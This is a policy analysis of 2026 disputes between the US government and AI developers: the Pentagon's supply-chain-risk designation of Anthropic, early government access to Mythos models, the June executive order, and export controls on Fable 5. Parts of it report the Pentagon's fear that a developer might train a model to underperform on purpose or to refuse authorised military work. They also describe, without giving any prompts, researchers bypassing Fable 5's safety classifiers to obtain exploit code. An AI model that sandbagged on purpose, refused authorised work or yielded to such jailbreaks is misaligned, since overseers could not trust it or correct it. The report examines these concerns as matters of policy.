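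The Pentagon argued that the limits were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. It also objected to a company having any veto over military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. But the objection doesn't address Amodei's point about surveillance, that some harmful uses are legal.

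Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act, the law behind rated orders, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

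Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then ordered the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company.

*Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) says the emails show that the dispute was over guardrails, not access. The Pentagon already had the model and wanted to use it on its own terms. The dispute therefore wasn't about early access or permission to release, but it showed other developers what officials might do to a company that refused them.

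### OpenAI's classified contract

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says OpenAI signed the day after the government acted, and argues that OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's treatment. The contract covered classified systems, which Anthropic had been the first big developer to work on.

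The timing only partly supports that reading. OpenAI and the Pentagon are unlikely to have written a contract for classified work in a day, so they were probably negotiating before the sanctions. OpenAI could have known about the threat by then, or it could simply have wanted the business. Canadian Lawyer reported that both OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demands.

It is less clear what OpenAI conceded. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". The term "safety layer" suggests that OpenAI relied at least partly on technical controls, while Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. Amodei was describing a rival on the day he lost a customer to it, so his memo is weak evidence of how well those controls worked.

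### What the designation does

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases because an adversary might use the supplier's products to spy on or sabotage government systems. Anthropic was the first American company to receive one, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

The Pentagon made two designations under different laws, so there are two court cases. One designation rests on section 3252 of Title 10, which dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those for intelligence and for commanding forces. Under that section, the Secretary must first find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would be enough. As Anthropic's appeal brief explains, the other designation rests on section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on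 supply-chain security in federal purchasing.

Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity went much further than section 3252 allows. Government lawyers retreated from it in court, saying contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. By then the announcement had prompted more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about the company, and it feared losing several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue if the measures stood.

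### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and the two bans on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled them unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had skipped steps that section 3252 requires. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here".

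A federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court voted two to one to uphold the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

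The main disagreement is about future models. Neither side in the California case disputed that Anthropic can't reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon is running it. But the Pentagon will want newer models, and Anthropic trains those outside the Pentagon's control. A company that objected to some military uses could train a model to perform badly at them, and the Pentagon might not detect this in testing.

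Lin answered that the same is true of any developer's model, as the government had conceded. That left only "trust" to distinguish Anthropic from other developers, and the evidence for distrust was mostly that the company had argued with the Pentagon in the press. A supplier that states its objections openly and offers to help its customer leave is also an unlikely saboteur. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, replied that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to call the company a potential saboteur.

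The government's motive matters to other developers. If Lin is right about it, a company that refused the terms quietly might have lost only a contract. The government told her that it would have seen the same risk in Anthropic without any public statements. By that account, refusing the terms could alone lead to a designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

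The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its work. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

### Mythos Preview

On 7 April, a day before the Washington court refused to suspend the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The company judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. It set up Project Glasswing to use the model for defence, and gave about 40 organisations access, naming 12 of them. Axios reported that most used it to look for security flaws in their own systems.

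Anthropic decided for itself who would get Mythos first, and no official had told it to hold the model back. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use the model. Government bodies then got access at different times.

| Body | Earliest reported access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | April | Two unnamed sources; one said others in the Defense Department used it too |
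| NASA | April | News reports that Lin cited |
| AISI | April | Britain's counterparts to the NSA said they had access through it |
| CAISI | Spring, before CISA | Axios report |
| CISA | About 10 June | Unnamed sources |

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so part of the department was adopting a new Anthropic model while its leaders called the company a risk. This did not necessarily break any rule, because a March Pentagon memo had given offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and April fell within that period. It was still odd to adopt the company's newest model while phasing out its products.

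The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks and helps companies defend theirs, waited about two months longer than the NSA for Mythos Preview. It still did not have the model when Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) described a "patchwork" of agencies with access and said the White House was still negotiating. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 17 June that the agency had received it about a week earlier. That was days before the Commerce Department blocked two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

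If the government had wanted Mythos only to protect the public, CISA should have been among the first agencies to get it. The order in which agencies got the model suggests that intelligence needs mattered more, but there are other explanations. The NSA also defends government networks, and it is unclear what it did with the model. It is also unclear whether Anthropic, the White House or CISA itself caused CISA's delay in getting access. Even when CISA got access, the White House had set no clear limits on how the agency should use the model.

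### The White House meeting

On Friday 17 April, Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They discussed how the government might use Mythos, along with Anthropic's wider plans and its security practices. Both sides called the meeting productive, and Axios' sources expected the next steps to concern departments other than the Pentagon. The Treasury had announced on 2 March that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

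No price, time limit, restriction on government use or promise about the designation has emerged from the meeting. Anthropic asked the Pentagon that same day to withdraw the designation, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal*. Amodei may have hoped that goodwill over Mythos would help, but asking an agency to reconsider is also an ordinary legal step. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

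In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies adopt new Anthropic models despite the designation. Some officials also wanted the government to have first access to new models, without the power to block their release.

### Who needed whom

In February the government had most of the leverage. Hegseth could tell Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and Anthropic stood to lose far more than its Pentagon contract. Anthropic gained leverage in April because it had Mythos, whose capabilities several agencies wanted and couldn't yet buy elsewhere. It could also refuse them access, since it was already withholding the model from almost everyone.

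That advantage didn't last long. OpenAI soon offered governments its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and by early May Axios considered GPT-5.5 a match for Mythos. Cyber Command, which runs the military's hacking operations, was also building systems that let it swap one company's model for another's, so that the military wouldn't depend on any one developer.

Sharing Mythos also helped Anthropic in court. Lin treated the government's interest in the model as evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage. The government could have replied that using a model to find software flaws is much less risky than relying on it in combat, but it gave her no evidence explaining the cooperation. Anthropic may have shared the model for other reasons. It had worked with the agencies for years, and after the August ruling it said it wanted to keep "working productively with the government",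 according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

There is no evidence that Anthropic traded access to Mythos for anything. No known document or testimony links the agencies' access to the designation, the lawsuits or a new contract. Anthropic also could not have exchanged access for permission to release Mythos Preview, because it needed no permission and had chosen not to make the model generally available. If it hoped for relief from the Pentagon, it had received none by June.

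## The June 2026 order on early government access

In the spring of 2026, agencies got Mythos Preview separately, at different times and on unpublished terms. In the June order, President Trump told officials to design a single procedure for models of that kind. Most of the order concerns the government's own defences against AI-assisted hacking. Section 3 deals with access to new models, and lawyers, senators and journalists have read it in conflicting ways.

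### The procedure in section 3

Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to design the procedure in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. In the text the White House issued, the procedure has four parts.

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
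2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is above the threshold.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The stated aims are to promote "secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

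Developers can choose whether to do any of this. The agencies must design a framework through which developers "would be able to" take these steps. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered only five days would still be within the order's terms.

The sentence about the NSA's role is badly drafted. It gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, but the clause before it covers both setting the threshold and sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so it is unclear which determination is meant. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm's commentary, interprets it as giving the NSA the final say over which models are covered. The letter from the Office of Senator Budd interprets it as letting the director decide when to share the assessments. Read literally, it could also mean that the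 director only sets the threshold and others apply it. Most commentators agree with Arnold & Porter, whose reading would let the head of an intelligence agency decide whether individual commercial products are covered.

The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. The Commerce Department isn't on that list.

### When the 30 days run

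Many reports described the 30 days as a review before public release. In *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, Mitchell (2026) wrote that the order asked companies for 30 days to review their models "before release". Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* described a single 30-day period before release for both the government and the trusted partners.

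The 30 days run before the release to trusted partners. The partners then have the model before the public does, and the order doesn't limit how long. Suppose a developer wants to give its partners a model on 1 October. The government could have it from 1 September. If the partners then take six weeks to repair their systems, the public gets the model on 12 November, 72 days after the government. The law firm Fenwick warned clients about this longer delay in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026).

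Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) corrected the mistake soon after the signing and raised the more worrying possibility that the government and a developer could keep a model within a small group indefinitely, because the order doesn't define a trusted partner or require a general release. The developer would have to cooperate, and a company that sells to the public has an obvious reason to refuse. But Just Security argues that the largest developers could also gain from becoming the government's chosen partners while smaller rivals are left out.

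The phrase "other trusted partners" also implies that the government is itself a trusted partner. The partners get a model early to use it, which is a different role from inspecting it.

### No pass mark and no stated purpose

The order's threshold measures how capable a model is, so a model that is very good at hacking would be covered even if it had excellent safeguards. The order contains no standard for deciding whether a covered model is safe to release.

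Two weeks before the signing, Mitchell's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026) reported, citing sources, that the draft would postpone deciding what to do if officials found a model dangerous. The signed order doesn't settle the question either. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that if the 30 days ran out before the tests were finished, or if officials and the developer disagreed about a fix, the developer could apparently release the model anyway, knowing that it might face legal and financial consequences.

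The threshold also covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. Starting with cybersecurity is practical because, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out, testers can check fairly objectively whether a model has exploited a software flaw, while tests for biological risk are more disputed. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that any such trigger, classified or not, should only be a first screen. Officials would also need to look at how the developer plans to release the model, whether anyone can download its weights, and how later training has changed it.

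The order doesn't state what the government's 30 days are for. It calls for requirements on use and nondisclosure, which suggests that the drafters expected some limits, but they left those to the framework. The agencies finished the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October.

The order also provides for operational use of the models in cyber defence. A clause in Section 2 directs CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". This would benefit organisations that can't afford much security of their own, but the clause doesn't specify whether they would get the models before or after general release.

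The order neither authorises nor forbids agencies to use early access for attacks on foreign networks. One policy aim in section 1, to "cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities", could cover defence or attack. Three days later, in NSPM-11, Trump called for making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", as the Congressional Research Service noted. The administration therefore wanted these models for its own work as well as for testing, but neither document shows that it planned to use the 30 days for its own work.

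A developer would have little recourse if an agency exceeded a limit on use. Section 5 includes the usual statement that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. To enforce such a limit, a developer would need a separate contract or a law that the agency had broken.

### The order on the five tests

| Test | What the order provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tester separate from operational users? | The NSA's director decides what is covered, and access goes to "the Federal Government" as a whole | No |
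| Is government use confined to testing? | "Appropriate" requirements on use, with no content | Left to the framework |
| Are criteria and findings public? | The benchmark is classified; developers and researchers may see assessments | No |
| Can findings change a release? | Only if the developer agrees | Not by right |
| Is any wait limited and tied to risk? | At most 30 days for the partners; no limit for the public | Only in part |

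The order does worse than CAISI's voluntary testing on the first and last tests, since CAISI doesn't hack and its agreements made nobody wait. The comparison is a little unfair, because the order calls for a framework to be written, and a good framework could have limited the government's use of models to testing and set a date for public release. But even a good framework could hardly have met the first test, because Trump had already given the central decision to the NSA.

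### How 90 days became 30

At the start of May, officials were discussing much stronger measures than the June order. Just Security reported that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested checking new models before release "just like an FDA drug", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

By 8 May the plan was milder, with a draft that would not require government approval for new models, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026). On 19 May the national cyber director's office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and others on an order with a 90-day window, according to *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (Srivastava, 2026). The White House then invited the heads of leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May.

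The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, had phoned him to object (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

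Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system could become compulsory. OpenAI, however, reportedly supported the order (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Days earlier, Trump's ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged him to go further and make testing mandatory. Politico gave a different explanation for the cancellation: the top executives couldn't attend, and Trump didn't want to sign the order in front of their deputies.

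The leaked draft, published in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, is almost identical to the order Trump signed on 2 June. The main change is from "up to 90 days" to "up to 30 days". The signed version also names the Commerce Secretary among the officials to consult, where the draft named only the director of NIST, who works for him. The draft already contained the statement that the order creates no licensing requirement, which some commentary treated as a late concession.

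Sacks called the shorter window a "game changer" because developers could now take part "without delaying new model releases". He had a point about the 90-day window. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a three-month period in which developers released six models, so a full review of each could have created a queue at the testing agencies. But shortening the window to 30 days did not address the concern that a voluntary review could become compulsory.

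### The NSA and the Commerce Department

Officials also disagreed about who would do the testing. In May, Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* described the administration as "sharply split" over giving the intelligence agencies a bigger role. Commerce officials resisted a plan to put an evaluation centre in those agencies. A week later, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* reported that the White House seemed to favour the intelligence agencies.

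The order gave the NSA the most important decision and left Commerce with an advisory role, though it didn't create the new centre. The Brennan Center pointed out that CISA, one of the NSA's two partners, had lost a third of its staff and that the Treasury, the other, had little expertise beyond threats to banks. Much of the technical work was therefore likely to fall to the NSA.

There is a good case for involving the NSA. Its hackers are good judges of what a model can do, and senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far more difficult without Mythos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told a conference in May that it would be "insane" not to give the agency early access, Defense One reported.

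But both arguments are about using the models. Himes wanted the NSA to have "the most capable hacking tools", which would be a reason for early access even if a model needed no safety testing. He also thought Commerce should have a role. Lawfare's Tom Uren argued on oversight grounds that intelligence experts should help assess models but not control the whole process, because the NSA doesn't specialise in biological or chemical weapons. Budd likewise praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let CAISI keep testing and publishing alongside it.

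Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected to the secrecy of the NSA's decision. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense, he wrote that a developer can't see the benchmark or contest the result, and can't decline the label even if it declines the program.

He is right that the order provides no appeal. His objection is strongest for models already on sale, which the NSA can test without asking anyone. To test an unreleased model, the agency would normally need the developer's help, so a company that declined to take part might also avoid the label, at least until it released the model.

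The label imposes no duty on a developer, but it could matter if other officials relied on it, for example when awarding contracts or deciding whether to restrict a model. Arnold & Porter also warned that voluntary standards can later become requirements. Some secrecy about the test is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. That doesn't justify withholding a developer's own result or denying the developer a chance to reply.

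### Why mandatory licensing would need a statute

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for such a requirement, but section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's wording, although the legal basis for doing so was disputed.

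Trump gave up little by including the disclaimer, because a president can't create a general licensing system by order without authority from the Constitution or Congress. The June order cites no particular statute. Just Security expected courts to quickly stop a permit scheme with no plausible legal basis.

The Defense Production Act is the law usually suggested as a basis for requiring developers to submit models for review. It lets the government place priority orders (Title I), pay for more production (Title III), and collect information from companies, such as their books and records (Title VII). Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, went through the Act's main parts and found no clear basis for such a requirement. They thought using emergency economic powers or the Communications Act would stretch those laws even further.

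*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives two further reasons. First, the Defense Production Act exists to secure supplies for the government, while a licensing system would restrict what companies supply to everyone else. Second, under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to reject a plan to shift power generation away from coal, because Congress hadn't clearly authorised it. Control over the release of AI models would almost certainly count as a major question. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

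The law isn't entirely settled. Mark and Scher note that President Biden's reporting order relied on the same Act, and that nobody challenged the order in court before Trump revoked it. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, thought that existing laws, including export controls, might achieve some of the aims of a licensing system. But they too concluded that a robust licensing system would "almost certainly require new legislation".

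A statute would also have to protect free speech if courts decided that the First Amendment covers AI models. Mark and Scher explain that for many kinds of licence that affect speech, the government must provide clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and must itself justify each refusal. The June procedure would fall short of these requirements if Congress made it compulsory without changing it, because its standard is classified, the partner stage has no deadline and developers have no appeal.

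Another difficulty would be the slow pace of ordinary rule-making. The White House budget office can take 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final review can take another 90 days. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule, and developers may release several models in that time. Congress could shorten the process, but the president can't waive all of it by himself.

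Critics with very different politics want Congress to act. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes drug-style approval of AI models but argues that a formal system would at least provide public reasons and appeals. The left-leaning Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

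Some members of Congress have proposed such powers. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Unlike the June order, such a law could bind a developer that refused to cooperate.

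## Models blocked and released, June and July 2026

The June order left developers free to release their models, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 a week later, on Tuesday 9 June. The same day, it gave selected partners in Project Glasswing access to Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. It had withdrawn both models by the night of Friday 12 June. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 two weeks later, at first only to customers on a list the government had seen.

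| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners | Unreleased |
| 12–26 June | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Unreleased |
| 26–30 June | Withdrawn | Over 100 approved US organisations | About 20 approved customers |
| 1–8 July | The public | Selected organisations | Approved customers |
| From 9 July | The public | Selected organisations | The public |

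### From launch to withdrawal

On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had got Fable 5 to give them restricted information about cyberattacks, according to media reports collected by Nolan (2026) in *A warning from Amazon*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the test on its own initiative, as one source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model.

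Accounts of the next 24 hours differ. David Sacks, who had helped weaken the June order, wrote that Dario Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and used export controls as a last resort. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat. Amodei argued in several calls that the flaw was narrow. Both sides' versions fit the same sequence, in which officials wanted the model withdrawn, Amodei didn't agree, and an order followed.

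Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The term "foreign person" includes anyone in the United States who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's researchers. It took effect immediately and carried penalties. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

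### Whether access to a model is an export

American export law covers technology and software as well as goods. The Commerce Department normally publishes a rule that names an item and the destinations for which it needs a licence. The department's export bureau, BIS, can also privately notify a single company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters need no public comment period, and BIS had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

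Lutnick cited two powers, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's order applied to every country, including allies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

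It is also unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argued that the weights are the best fit because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would have applied only to the company's foreign employees. A model's answers might also count, since the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. That theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop those answers.

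Lutnick's order went further and treated any use of the running model as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet isn't an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law didn't already cover it.

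The government's best reply is that access could let a foreign laboratory copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Access would then look more like a transfer of technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of distillation. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing models to ordinary programs. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model a controlled release.

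Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later. The order was legally separate from the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation, though the law professor Jessica Tillipman told Breaking Defense (2026) that either side could use it to support its arguments in the cases over that designation.

### How dangerous the flaw was

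Officials had good reasons to worry about Fable 5, including several that came from Anthropic itself. The company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, or filters, and an outside team found a way past them within about two days of the launch.

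Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but that it expected someone to find one eventually. An official who heard from Jassy on Thursday couldn't yet know how broadly Amazon's method worked. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used it. The basis for that suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

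The flaw itself looks much less alarming. Amazon's researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Sacks said the method made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration with eight other models, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded. If that result holds, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

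Anthropic ran those tests to defend itself, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The government has published no evidence to the contrary.

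The alarm on 11 June was therefore reasonable, but the case for 18 days of controls is weaker. Anthropic said publicly on 12 June that GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon's report described. A rule about foreigners also fit the stated danger poorly, because an American criminal could have used the same prompts.

One official gave a different reason for the length of the block, telling Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). That would give defenders a head start, which they would have needed even if Amazon's flaw had been fixed.

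The block was coercive, but officials did not use it to obtain access, either through an exchange or through an implied threat. In every account, they wanted Anthropic to fix the model or take it down and did not ask for more access to it. Parts of the government already had Mythos 5.

### What the NSA lost

Some NSA analysts learned on Friday 19 June that they would lose access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), which cited two people familiar with the matter. One of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

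Nothing in Lutnick's letter barred an American agency from using the model. The NSA's red teams reportedly had access only because they took part in Project Glasswing. When Anthropic shut the model down for all its partners, they lost it too. (It is unclear why the analysts heard a week after everyone else.)

They seem to have been using it for defence. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". The Economist's defence editor later wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood and the work was an exercise to test internal networks. Either way, the order took away a tool that people were using to find security flaws in government systems, while officials were saying the model must stay off until those systems were secure.

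The process may partly explain this. An ordinary export licence goes to the Defense, State and Energy departments for review, but an "is informed" letter doesn't have to. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone to them (S&P Global, 2026). The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so nobody was obliged to ask it what it would lose. If officials aimed to keep Mythos 5 for the state on 12 June, they went about it badly. The episode looks more like alarm or haste, and it involved no trade.

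### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic got the block lifted after two weeks of intense talks. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, and the company trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also refused harmless coding requests more often, and those requests then went to an older model, Opus 4.8.

On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to organisations on a list attached to his letter. He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, stayed off until 1 July. Releasing Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, because they knew every name on the list. For five days,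 some federal agencies and approved companies had the model's full hacking abilities while the public had neither version.

The letters describe Anthropic's commitments only in general terms. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, Axios reported. His 30 June letter, which lifted the controls, extended this commitment to future releases and added the duties, described earlier, on security risks and malicious activity.

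Anthropic was more specific in its announcement that day. It promised to:

- give "designated government partners" expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that come with them
- assign technical staff to work beside the government's evaluators
- notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the repairs
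- share its threat intelligence reports with them before publication
- provide computing power for government testing and joint research
- help to write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

The stated purpose of the early access is to let officials evaluate what a model can do and test its guardrails before broad release. That is clearer than anything in the June order. But Anthropic set no number of days, named no agencies and listed no prohibited uses. It also did not promise to wait for anyone's approval before releasing a model.

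The lifting of the controls came closer to an explicit exchange than any other event in these weeks, because Lutnick put his conditions in writing. He didn't name early access among them, but "protocols" for future "releases" could easily include it, and Anthropic offered it the same day. This suggests fairly strongly that access was part of the exchange. The main reason for doubt is that the new classifier dealt with the flaw that had prompted the controls, which may have been enough to get them lifted.

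Anthropic also said it would keep coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners at home and abroad, although it no longer needed a licence to do so and officials had given up formal control over who got the model.

### GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still off the market, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Axios reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June.

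OpenAI's own assessment was milder, placing the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, below the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical. But OpenAI admitted that tests can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for releasing the model in phases.

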